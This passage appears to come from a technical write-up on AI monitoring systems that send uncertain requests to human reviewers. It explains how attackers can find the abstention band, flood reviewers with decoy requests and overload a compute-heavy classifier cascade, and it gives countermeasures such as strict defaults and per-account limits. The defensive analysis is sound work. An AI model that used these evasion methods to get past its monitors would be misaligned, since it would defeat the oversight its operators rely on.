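An attacker may look for the abstention band. If unreviewed cases go through by default, a request that looks slightly suspicious has a better chance of getting through than one the monitor blocks outright. The attacker can also tell that a request has landed in the band from a visible delay or a switch to another model. The default should therefore never be more permissive than a reviewer would be.

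Attackers can also flood the reviewers. Suppose the team can handle 10,000 of the 30,000 cases that normally fall in the band, and an attacker adds 50,000 more. The team can then review only one case in eight, and the harmless decoys make the real attack easier for reviewers to miss. If the system blocks whatever the team can't review, the flood no longer helps the attack get through, but it causes the system to block more honest users whose requests fall in the band.

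An operator can limit how many reviews each account gets and apply the strict default only to accounts that exceed the limit. Attackers with many accounts can partly get around this. Watching the share of traffic in the band also helps, since a sudden jump means either that the traffic has changed or that someone is testing the monitor. A cascade faces a similar risk, because a flood of suspicious requests sends more traffic to the classifier that uses more compute. Its operator needs spare computing capacity or a rule for what happens when that runs out.
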